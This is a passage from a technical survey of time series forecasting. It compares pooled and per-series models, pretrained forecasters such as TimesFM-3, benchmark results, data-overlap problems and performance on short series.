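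Montero-Manso and Hyndman see this as evidence that the single linear model was too simple. But random groups of 4,800 series should have almost the same best coefficients, unless a few extreme series strongly influence the least-squares fit. Dividing the collection confines each extreme series' influence to its own group, which could also explain the improvement. Repeating the experiment with a fitting method less sensitive to extreme values would help distinguish the two explanations.

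### All 100,000 M4 series in one model

The most demanding test of variety put the yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily and hourly M4 series into one collection. The shortest series limited the pooled models to 12 past values. Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared forecasts one step ahead, with these results:

| Model | MASE |
|---|---|
| Pooled linear | 0.928 |
| Pooled linear, one model per frequency | 0.856 |
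| Pooled network | 0.815 |
| Theta | 0.775 |
| AutoETS | 0.764 |
| Pooled network, one per frequency | 0.763 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.762 |
| Pooled network with frequency and other series features | 0.760 |

Pooling without nonlinearity fails here, since the pooled linear model is 22% worse than AutoARIMA. Replacing the linear model with a network closes 68% of that gap, and using a separate linear model for each frequency closes 43%. Using a separate network for each frequency closes 99%.

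Nonlinearity matters so much in this test because the same 12 numbers can cover 12 years, one year or half a day. In a monthly series, the oldest of the 12 values is from the same calendar month as the forecast, so it should get a large weight if the series is seasonal. In a yearly series, that value is 12 years old and of little use for forecasting next year. A single linear model has to give it the same weight in both cases, while a network can adjust the weight to the pattern of the 12 values. The network's advantage therefore doesn't prove that individual M4 series contain nonlinear patterns.

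The network with added features leads AutoARIMA by 0.002, or 0.3%, which is a negligible improvement in accuracy. Still, it is impressive that one function can match 100,000 separate models on such varied data, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman call the network's performance strong evidence for complex pooled models.

The test also puts the pooled models at a disadvantage. AutoARIMA is given each series' frequency and uses its full history, while the pooled models use only 12 past values, less than one daily cycle in an hourly series. Pooled models that are trained separately for each frequency and use more past values beat the per-series methods throughout M4.

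### Simulated collections

With real data, nobody knows whether the underlying patterns are linear. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, avoided this problem by simulating series from five known processes. Two are linear: an autoregression on the last three values and a seasonal one on the value 12 months earlier. The other three are nonlinear. In the logistic map, which biologists use to describe population growth, each value depends on the previous one through

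yₜ = max(r yₜ₋₁(1 − yₜ₋₁) + εₜ/10, 0)

so growth slows as the population nears its limit. A threshold autoregression switches to different coefficients when a past value crosses a threshold. The Mackey–Glass equation, originally a model of white blood cell counts in leukaemia, produces chaotic fluctuations.

The researchers created collections of up to 100 series. The series in a collection either all shared the same coefficients or each had their own. The researchers simulated 1,000 collections for each setting of the first three processes and 100 for each setting of the other two. The table shows average sMAPE in per cent for collections of 100 series. All models in a row used the same number of past values as inputs, between 3 and 15, but the recurrent network also carries a state along the whole series.

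| Process and series length | Per-series autoregression | Pooled autoregression | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same coefficients, short series** | | | | | |
| Autoregression, 18 | 19.53 | 17.71 | 18.12 | 18.91 | 19.25 |
| Seasonal, 24 | 7.69 | 4.93 | 4.90 | 4.86 | 5.19 |
| Logistic map, 60 | 57.67 | 53.37 | 49.21 | 50.15 | 50.43 |
| Threshold, 60 | 23.89 | 21.21 | 20.57 | 20.69 | 21.09 |
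| Mackey–Glass, 60 | 9.22 | 7.13 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| **Same coefficients, longer series** | | | | | |
| Autoregression, 180 | 21.63 | 21.08 | 21.22 | 21.84 | 21.72 |
| Seasonal, 240 | 13.49 | 13.19 | 14.03 | 13.22 | 13.29 |
| Logistic map, 600 | 52.65 | 52.46 | 48.12 | 47.50 | 46.80 |
| Threshold, 240 | 25.10 | 24.50 | 23.68 | 23.84 | 23.80 |
| Mackey–Glass, 240 | 7.99 | 7.77 | 1.20 | 2.59 | 0.45 |
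| **Different coefficients, longer series** | | | | | |
| Autoregression, 180 | 20.34 | 21.72 | 20.88 | 22.21 | 21.85 |
| Seasonal, 240 | 21.65 | 22.02 | 22.15 | 22.98 | 22.84 |
| Logistic map, 600 | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.54 | 28.18 | 27.45 |
| Threshold, 240 | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.93 | 26.00 | 25.82 |
| Mackey–Glass, 240 | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 | 14.05 | 9.59 |

The first two columns of results show the effect of pooling alone. When short series share their coefficients, pooling lowers the error by 1.8 to 4.3 points, whether the process is linear or not. With longer series the gain is at most 0.6 points, because each series contains almost enough data to estimate its own coefficients. When the coefficients differ, pooling a linear model makes the forecasts worse for every process except the threshold autoregression.

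Comparing the pooled autoregression with the last three columns shows how much nonlinearity helps. The gain is very large for the Mackey–Glass series and substantial for the logistic map when the series share their coefficients. For short threshold series, pooling lowers the error by 2.7 points and the best nonlinear model lowers it by only another 0.6, even though the process is nonlinear. On linear series with shared coefficients, nonlinear models gain almost nothing or do slightly worse.

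Linear series with different coefficients test whether a pooled network can tell series apart. On the third-order autoregressions, extending the recurrent network's input from 3 values to 10 lowered its error from 21.78% to 20.88%, while the pooled linear model stayed at 21.72%. The network therefore beat the linear model even though no series contained a nonlinear pattern. This fits the theory that a network, unlike a linear rule, can estimate a series' coefficients from its recent values. However, the feed-forward network and the boosted trees did not manage to do this, and separate autoregressions were still the most accurate when each series had 180 values.

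Boosted trees had the lowest error in five of the 15 rows, all for nonlinear processes, and the recurrent network had the lowest in four. The trees were also much faster than the networks, taking 10 seconds on 100 threshold series of 240 values each, compared with 11 minutes for the feed-forward network and three hours for the recurrent one. The pooled autoregression took half a second and the separate autoregressions nearly two minutes.

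Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks and boosted trees are good choices when little is known about the data, and that linear models are best when the patterns are known to be linear. Their collections are less varied than M4 because all the series in each one came from the same type of process and differed only in their coefficients.

### Grouping series and adding features

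A forecaster who knows that a collection contains different kinds of series can fit a separate model to each kind or give a single model a label for each series. Hewamalage and colleagues tested labels on logistic-map collections with four sets of coefficients. The label lowered the recurrent network's sMAPE from 38.27% to 36.68%, the feed-forward network's from 39.13% to 38.40%, and the boosted trees' from 37.39% to 37.05%.

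The pooled linear model stayed at 38.89%. In a linear model without separate coefficients for each group, a group label only adds a constant to that group's forecasts and leaves the weights on past values unchanged.

Useful groups are not always known in advance. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) groups series by how accurately each group's model forecasts them on validation data. If a group's own model does not help, its series are forecast with the pooled model, which covers the whole collection. On traffic-sensor data, the pooled model beat separate models at every horizon, and grouping improved on the pooled model.

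Another option is to pool only part of the model. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) forecasts investment by using all the series to estimate how strongly past values persist, then using separate models for different blocks of series to predict what remains. This beat a fully pooled model in every test period. Estimating persistence separately for each block made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the series shared this part of their behaviour.

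Putting series on a common scale can remove information that a pooled model could use. The share of time that vehicles occupy a motorway lane cannot exceed 1, for example, but after rescaling, a nearly full lane may look like a half-empty one. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests of a network with 12 past values, rescaling lowered MASE by 5.0% on average but raised the mean absolute error in original units by 2.1%. When the network also received the original scale as an input, rescaling lowered MASE by 5.2% and the mean absolute error by 0.4%.

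### The dispute over linear models and transformers

Researchers who forecast hundreds of steps ahead have argued separately about nonlinearity. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) compared transformers with a single linear layer that calculates every future value directly from the input window. One version, DLinear, which first separates the trend from the rest of the window, matched or beat the transformers of the time on the standard benchmarks.

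Later work found evidence for both sides. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites FITS, a model with a single linear layer that works on the frequencies in a series. FITS has 10,000 to 50,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the transformers, yet it matches PatchTST, a transformer that divides each series into short segments. Zhou and colleagues list other studies in which larger transformers brought little improvement.

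Simulations show where linear models fall short. In *TimeSynth* (2026), linear models predicted either a simple oscillation or the overall average, whatever the signal. They seemed robust to noise only because they never captured the signal's structure. Convolutional networks and transformers clearly outperformed them on the more complex signals. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* (2026) used very noisy data with many input variables. A linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients did well when the effects were linear, but only the transformer detected effects that depended on combinations of inputs.

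In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmark results conflict partly because the models differ in more than architecture. Some models are pooled, some are fitted to each series separately and some are hybrids, and often readers can tell which only from the code. Some also receive calendar information that others lack.

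In experiments that changed one design choice at a time and forecast 96 steps ahead, adding parameters specific to each series lowered a standard transformer's mean squared error by 10% on electricity data and 14% on weather data. However, it raised the error by 6% on road traffic data. Adding calendar information lowered the same transformer's error on the traffic data by 13% and PatchTST's by 7%.

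They then gave all the models the same inputs and tuned their settings. The table shows mean squared errors on rescaled data:

| Collection | Pooled linear | Per-series linear | Feed-forward network | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 321 customers | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| Weather, 21 variables | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Road traffic, 862 sensors | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.376 | 0.345 | 0.407 |
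| Solar power, 137 plants | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.246 |

PatchTST applies the same weights to every series, so comparing it with the pooled linear model comes close to isolating the effect of nonlinearity. Its error is 11% to 16% lower, though a difference in calendar inputs or series-specific parameters can have an effect of similar size. The comparison is less clean for the feed-forward network, because Moretti and colleagues describe their simple networks as hybrids with some series-specific parameters.

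Pooling makes little difference to the linear models on three of the collections. These have hourly or ten-minute data with thousands of values per series, enough to fit a separate linear model to each. Nonlinearity therefore helps more than pooling on these collections, whose series are more similar. On the weather data, which mix different physical quantities, separate linear models have an error 17% lower than the pooled one and slightly lower than the networks.

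### Where the ranking reverses

Average scores can also hide conditions in which small per-series models are still better. *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024) compared NHITS, a pooled network, with ARIMA, AutoETS, Theta and simpler methods on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and tourism. NHITS is a successor to N-BEATS that processes each series at several levels of detail and was designed for long horizons. They trained one network for each frequency in each collection.

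A follow-up, *ModelRadar* (2025), tested 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. The table shows the methods with the lowest sMAPE in each condition.

| Condition | *Forecasting with Deep Learning* | *ModelRadar* |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | NHITS | NHITS, then AutoETS |
| One step ahead | NHITS, Theta and AutoETS about equal | AutoETS and Theta |
| Last step of the forecast | NHITS | NHITS |
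| Stationary series | Not tested | Theta |
| Non-stationary series | Not tested | NHITS |
| Series that seasonal naive forecasts worst | NHITS, by a smaller margin | Simple exponential smoothing |
| Unusual observations | AutoETS | Several methods ahead of NHITS, including AutoETS and Theta |

The forecast horizon is the most useful of these conditions, because the forecaster always knows it in advance. For the next month or quarter, AutoETS and Theta are at least as accurate as NHITS, but NHITS is more accurate by the end of the forecast period. Makridakis and colleagues found a similar reversal on M3 and traced part of it to the different errors that the models minimise in training.

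NHITS's overall lead is also a poor guide to how it performs on any single series. Cerqueira and colleagues found that it beat Theta on only about half of the series. Its average error was lower because it avoided some very large errors. On the 5% of series that each method forecast worst, NHITS had the lowest average error. In *ModelRadar*, NHITS and AutoETS were within 10% of each other on a substantial share of the series.

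The results for difficult series and unusual observations are harder to use. Both studies call an observation unusual if it falls outside the seasonal naive method's 99% prediction interval, and identify difficult series by that method's forecast errors. Forecasters can identify these cases only after they see the outcomes. Judging methods on extreme outcomes alone also favours those that tend to make extreme forecasts, even if they are less accurate the rest of the time.

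Neither study separates pooling from nonlinearity, since NHITS differs from the per-series methods in both. *ModelRadar* included three pooled linear models, one of them DLinear, and none ranked in the top three in any of the main categories. ARIMA did worst of the ten methods in the detailed comparison, but *ModelRadar* had limited ARIMA's search to 20 steps to save time. The stronger results of AutoETS and Theta are therefore better evidence about small per-series models than ARIMA's poor result is about ARIMA.

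## Networks trained in advance on other collections

The pooled models described so far learned from the collection they had to forecast. A hospital with only 20 short series has too little data for that, but a pretrained forecaster might help. Its developers train one large network on millions of series from many fields and publish the weights, and users apply it to their own series without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting and the networks time-series foundation models.

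The theory of pooling gives some reason to expect networks trained on other collections to work. A network that has learned to estimate how a series behaves from its recent values can do the same for a new series, provided that it saw enough similar ones in training. However, Montero-Manso and Hyndman's limit on over-fitting covers only new observations from the series used to fit the model, so a pretrained network's accuracy on unfamiliar series has to be tested on data.

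### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google Research released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes how the model works, and Ebrahim and colleagues add details from the published files.

TimesFM-3 first rescales the series and cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive values. A monthly series of 96 values gives three patches. If the values don't fill a whole number of patches, TimesFM-3 pads the start with zeros and marks them so that the network ignores them. A small network then turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, called a token. TimesFM-3 adds placeholder tokens for the future months.

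The tokens pass through 20 layers. In each layer, a procedure called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens in the same series. To find the weights, the network scores each of these tokens, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 1 give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The scores depend on what the tokens contain, so the same network can weight the past differently in different series.

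In between, other layers apply attention across series at the same point in time, so a forecast of ice cream sales can use cone sales or a schedule of planned promotions. If the user supplies only one series, these layers have nothing to combine.

At the end, the network converts the placeholder tokens into forecasts for the whole period at once. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, which allowed errors to accumulate. For every future month, TimesFM-3 gives nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of ten. The median is the point forecast.

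Meyer and colleagues trained their own forecaster, t0, to predict percentiles using the quantile loss, which was also used to train Chronos-2 and TiRex. For the 90th percentile, this loss multiplies the error by 0.9 if the outcome is above the forecast and by 0.1 if it is below. If the forecast is 130, the loss is 9 for an outcome of 140 and 1 for an outcome of 120. The average loss is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast one time in ten, which defines the 90th percentile. Random runs of patches were blanked out while t0 and TimesFM-3 were being trained, so that the networks would learn to forecast across long gaps.

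TimesFM-3's training data contain more than a trillion values. They include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, a public collection of series from many fields, and synthetic series. Synthetic series can make up most of the training data. In the smaller version of t0, real series supplied 8% to 12% of the training examples at any stage. The rest were mixtures of real series, random curves, and simulated systems in which some series influence others. Training that version took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

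Users do not have to train these networks themselves. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 values. TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds per series on 12 processor threads and 25 on a consumer graphics card. On a single processor core, Theta took 9 milliseconds, AutoETS 107 and AutoARIMA 2,370. The licence for TimesFM-3's weights forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, a restriction that TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 do not have.

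### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval is one of the two public benchmarks on which developers mostly compare pretrained forecasters. It has 97 tasks from 23 datasets in seven fields, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years. It divides a method's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. By this measure, TimesFM-3 led the pretrained models in September 2026 with a relative MASE of 0.667, ahead of Granite-PatchTST-FM (0.685), the larger version of t0 (0.687) and Chronos-2 (0.698). Meyer and colleagues compiled these results only for pretrained models, but they report that the statistical methods on the public leaderboards are systematically less accurate.

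Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, give figures for AutoARIMA and AutoETS on a benchmark of 100 tasks. They report a skill score:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (method's error / seasonal naive's error)

A method that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another has a skill of zero. The table shows skill in per cent for both the quantile loss and MASE, and higher values are better.

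| Method | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained** | | |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2 | 30.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9 | 26.5 |
| **Trained on each task's own series** | | |
| TFT, a transformer | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| DeepAR | 29.1 | 17.5 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| **Fitted to each series** | | |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3 | 11.6 |
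| Combination of statistical methods | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| Theta | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| AutoETS | −26.8 | 2.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 0 |

TimesFM-3 came out later and has the highest skill on the quantile loss, 48.7. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) confirms TimesFM-3's lead over 28 other methods. The TabPFN-3.5 network came sixth, although its developers built it for ordinary tables of data and gave it no extra training on time series. It forecasts by regression on calendar and seasonal features.

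The pretrained model TiRex has a MASE 21% lower than AutoARIMA's and 16% lower than the statistical combination's. AutoETS does much worse on the quantile loss than on MASE, so its predicted ranges must be far off on some tasks even where its point forecasts are reasonable.

Some of the benchmark's rules favour the pretrained models. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 values of each series. When AutoARIMA exceeded six hours on a task, which happened four times, they gave it the seasonal naive method's score. Chronos-2 can also use information such as prices and weather forecasts, which raised its skill from 40.9 to 47.0 on the 42 tasks that supply such data. TiRex uses none of this information but still leads the statistical methods by a wide margin.

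The pretrained models also beat the networks that learned from each task's own series. This suggests that a user without a large collection loses little by using a pretrained model. More than half of the tasks contain fewer than ten series, so DeepAR had little to learn from in them, although some record dozens of variables. The result is therefore weaker evidence about users who have a large collection.

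TimesFM-3 leads on a third benchmark, TIME, with a relative MASE of 0.640. TIME uses 50 datasets chosen from outside the usual training collections.

### Overlap between training and test data

A network trained on the test data may reproduce memorized outcomes instead of forecasting them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the developers of t0, traces the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets it identifies, only 6% were absent from every model's training data. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a set of Australian electricity demand series that was used as unseen data to test Chronos and TimesFM.

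Such overlaps are easy to miss because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data. One set of electricity readings appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. Solar power data from Alabama appear in several collections at five-minute, ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. TiRex's developers left these data out of training as a precaution, but noted that it is hard to check whether the versions are the same.

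Meyer and colleagues illustrate the possible effect of training on test data with an experiment by GIFT-Eval's developers, who compared two versions of the forecaster Moirai. One version's training data included 0.1% of the test data. On the affected datasets, its average percentage error was 8 points lower than the other's over short horizons and 29 points lower over long ones. The difference was 34 points for the largest network and 4 for the smallest, as one would expect if larger networks memorise more. But the developers trained the two versions on different collections, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

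A network can also learn about the test period from other series. For example, if its training data include the German stock index for 2020, which fell sharply that spring, it may forecast a similar fall in the American index even though that index was not in the training data. A real forecaster in December 2019 could not have used this information.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on 484 series and using them to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. The training data for seven other major stock indices ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. Up to 1 May, the second version had an average error of 190 index points, against 217 for the first. It did better during the crash in eight of ten pairs of runs, with results ranging from 37% better to 5% worse. For the rest of the year, the two versions were equally accurate.

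They also cite a larger effect in an experiment with public transport data from Madrid. A model trained only on other forms of transport forecast metro ridership, and its error was 43% lower when the training data extended into the test period. This was close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series moved closely with metro ridership.

These examples show that both kinds of overlap can affect results, but not how much they distort the main benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured the effects only in isolated cases. For a clean test, they propose requiring that the test series be new and that every test value come after the last training value of any model in the comparison.

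Fev-bench meets neither requirement in full. Developers must report which of its datasets they trained on, and the benchmark replaces their scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This affected 28 tasks for Moirai-2.0 and 10 for TimesFM-2.5. When Shchur and colleagues removed Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks that any other model had been trained on, the ranking did not change. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* states that the developers trained TimesFM-3 without the datasets in GIFT-Eval's training collection that overlap with fev-bench.

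The rule does not count training on the same dataset at another frequency as an overlap. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should, because hourly and daily versions of a series rise and fall together. The rule also does not cover different series from the same period. TIME uses new datasets but has the same weakness, because they date from 2020 to 2025 and TimesFM-3's training data run to late 2023.

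### Nine simulated processes

Simulated series avoid the problem of memorised outcomes because they do not exist until the experiment begins. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated nine processes at lengths of 24, 48, 96 and 200 values. They generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, or 7,200 in total, and forecast the next 12 values of each series. The table describes the processes and shows how often TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE.

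| Process | Small model that fits it | Lengths won by TimesFM-3 | Lengths won by AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with coefficient 0.7 | ARIMA | 4 | 0 |
| Autoregression with a moving-average term | ARIMA | 3 | 1 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with an upward drift | ARIMA | 0 | 1 |
| Seasonal ARIMA with a 12-month cycle | ARIMA | 0 | 3 |
| Level, trend and 12-month season that change slowly | Exponential smoothing | 0 | 2 |
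| Level with one sudden jump | Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Growth that slows towards a limit | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Demand in only 30% of periods | Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Autoregression whose noise varies in size | ARIMA, except for the noise | 2 | 2 |

The other methods were seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS and an equal-weight average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3 received only the values, while the statistical methods also received information about which processes had a 12-month cycle, which a forecaster with monthly data would usually know.

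Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, lengths, methods and statistical tests in a protocol on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts. They did not register it with an outside body, and its first public timestamp is from the next day. They chose two of their main summaries after seeing the forecasts: the number of settings won and each method's worst result.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 settings, AutoARIMA in 10, seasonal naive in 4, and each of the other three methods in 2. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the statistical average in 27 settings and significantly worse in 3. It was better than AutoARIMA in 11 and worse in 9. Four of the 16 settings where TimesFM-3 had the lowest error involved the intermittent series, where the result depends on the error measure.

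The first two processes are linear and belong to the ARIMA family, so TimesFM-3 could not gain accuracy on them by finding nonlinear patterns. It was still about as accurate as AutoARIMA. This is consistent with the idea that a network can learn from many series during pretraining how to estimate a linear model for a new one, although the experiment does not show what happens inside the network.

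Ebrahim and colleagues also tested an ARIMA model that was given the true number of terms and only had to estimate the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 settings that used an ARIMA process with constant noise. A forecaster who could identify the right form of the model would therefore still do better with ARIMA on such data, but AutoARIMA sometimes picks the wrong form.

On the seasonal ARIMA process, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's when the history covered at least four years. Even the seasonal naive method beat TimesFM-3 there. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input did not help, and it made the forecasts worse in seven of the eight seasonal settings.

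TimesFM-3's main strength was that it never did very badly. The next table shows each method's average MASE divided by the lowest average in the same setting, so the best method scores 1.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |
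| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

In a typical setting, TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA were almost equally close to the best method. AutoARIMA's worst result came on seasonal series with only two years of history. When a collection has thousands of varied series and nobody can inspect each one, avoiding such failures may matter more than being the best method in a few more settings.

Other pretrained models did not share this strength, so one model's reliability cannot be assumed of another. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. All but TimesFM-2.5 did slightly worse than AutoARIMA on this measure.

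TimesFM-3's lead also depends on whether the statistical methods are given the cycle length. In a further experiment, Ebrahim and colleagues drew each series' parameters at random, and TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, against 2.12 for the best statistical method. When they then made the statistical methods test for seasonality instead of giving them the cycle length, AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. The ratio fell because seasonal naive, which had been the best method in AutoARIMA's worst setting, did worse without the cycle length; AutoARIMA itself had not improved there.

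The simulations also do not rule out that TimesFM-3 benefited from training on synthetic series. Its training data did not include these 7,200 series but may have included others from similar processes.

### Monthly M4 series and recent economic data

Ebrahim and colleagues then tested the methods on real data. They randomly drew 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least ten years of history and forecast the competition's official 18-month test period, so they could compare pretrained models with the forecasts participants submitted in 2018. In a second test, they forecast 101 American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding 20 years of data.

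| Method | OWA, monthly M4 series | MASE, economic series |
|---|---|---|
| Combination with learned weights (second in M4) | 0.831 | Not tested |
| ES-RNN (first in M4) | 0.848 | Not tested |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 0.556 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 0.593 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.607 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.864 | 0.608 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.868 | 0.556 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 0.540 |
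| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 | 0.582 |
| AutoETS | 0.900 | 0.572 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 0.602 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 0.896 |

On the M4 series, four of the 2018 entries beat every pretrained model, and TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had placed fifth to seventh. ES-RNN and the combination with learned weights had both been trained on M4 itself. Training on the collection being forecast therefore still seems to help somewhat when the collection is large, although the differences are small. The 2018 entries' scores on this sample differ by up to 0.03 from their scores on all the monthly series, and the gaps between many of the methods are no larger than that.

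TimesFM-3 was only slightly ahead of the average of three statistical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared the two on up to three forecast periods per series, which was the only test on real data in their original protocol. In that test, the average had a MASE of 0.907, TimesFM-3 0.914 and AutoARIMA 0.923, and neither the average nor AutoARIMA differed significantly from TimesFM-3.

Some of the pretrained models may have had an advantage on M4. The original Chronos was trained on the monthly M4 series without their final 18 months, so its successor, Chronos-Bolt, may have been trained on them too. The documented real training data for TimesFM-3 exclude M4's monthly series, but its developers have not published details of the synthetic data.

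The economic data are a cleaner test, because the forecast period begins after TimesFM-3's documented training data end. AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, but the difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. Their median errors were also close, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates in 2024. TimesFM-3 differed significantly only from seasonal naive.

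TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the forecast period, so Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison for November 2025 onwards. Every model except TimesFM-3 had been released by then, and TimesFM-3's documented training data ended before that date. AutoARIMA again came first, with a MASE of 0.722 against 0.857 for TimesFM-3. However, the comparison covers only 101 economic series over the same few months, and a single economic surprise could affect many of them.

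The pretrained models' lead is much smaller in these tests than on fev-bench. TiRex's MASE was 21% below AutoARIMA's on fev-bench, but only 2% below it on the monthly M4 series and 3% above it on the economic data. Overlap between training and test data could explain part of the difference. The type of data probably also matters. Only 17 of fev-bench's 100 tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly series, and many of the others are hourly or more frequent. Hourly electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, while a standard seasonal ARIMA model allows for only one. A large lead on fev-bench is therefore a poor guide to the gain on monthly business data.

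## Short series

Training one network on many series, known as pooling, may answer the common objection that neural networks need long series. A network fitted to one short series has only that series' values to learn from, but a pooled network can learn from thousands of short series, so it may have plenty of data even when no single series does. Pooling adds little if the whole collection consists of a few short series. The evidence against networks is strongest for single series and weak for large collections.

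The length of the seasonal cycle matters as well as the number of values. Twenty-four values cover six yearly cycles if they are quarterly but only two if they are monthly. The shortest hourly series in M4 has 700 values, which cover 29 daily cycles but only four weekly ones.

### One model for one short series

In the 2018 study of M3 series, small statistical models forecast single short series better than networks did. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested whether longer series would change this result. They cut 90 series from several fields to 1,000 values each. They trained each method on the first 18 values, had it forecast the next one, then added the actual value to the training data and repeated the step until the series ended. They compared five statistical methods, including ARIMA, AutoETS and Theta,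 with five machine learning methods that used the last ten values as inputs.

The statistical methods ranked better on average with up to 144 training values. With more values, the machine learning methods ranked better on forecasts one step ahead and about the same on forecasts 18 steps ahead. Averaged over all training lengths, a rule-based regression had the best rank one step ahead (5.11 out of ten, against 5.26 for ARIMA), and ARIMA had the best rank over 18 steps (4.77 against 4.95).

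In monthly data, 144 values cover 12 years, which is longer than many businesses' records. But the experiment doesn't show how long a series must be for a network to outperform ARIMA, because it included no neural network. One of its five machine learning methods was a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Also, a monthly series of 1,000 values would span 83 years, so many of the 90 series were probably measured more often than monthly.

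### Many short series

In their later M3 study, Makridakis and colleagues tested pooled networks on the 1,045 monthly series they had used in 2018. The table shows sMAPE in per cent.

| Method | Month 1 | Months 1–6 | Months 13–18 | All 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perceptron for each series | 7.98 | 9.53 | 15.00 | 12.29 |
| Pooled feed-forward network | 10.35 | 10.09 | 13.69 | 11.51 |
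| DeepAR (pooled) | 8.05 | 9.23 | 13.60 | 11.25 |
| AutoETS | 8.24 | 9.09 | 13.72 | 11.17 |
| Average of ARIMA and AutoETS | 7.91 | 8.93 | 13.66 | 10.97 |
| All 200 pooled networks | 8.55 | 8.83 | 12.50 | 10.41 |

Over the full 18 months, the pooled feed-forward network beat the separate perceptrons, which are networks of the same general type, but it did worse in the first six months and much worse one month ahead. Its overall advantage therefore comes from the later months, where training on the whole forecast period also helps. DeepAR was about as accurate as the separate perceptrons over the first four months and clearly more accurate from the fifth month on. No single type of pooled network beat AutoETS overall.

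On the full M3 collection, the 200 networks' lead over the average of ARIMA and AutoETS was 7.3% on yearly series, 7.5% on quarterly series and 5.5% on monthly series. Yearly series tend to be much shorter than monthly ones, as they were in M4, so if short histories were a serious problem for pooled networks, the lead should have been smaller on yearly series. Other differences may also have affected the leads, because yearly series have no seasonality and M3 required forecasts only six steps ahead for them. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that a network trained to forecast fewer steps can fit each of them better.

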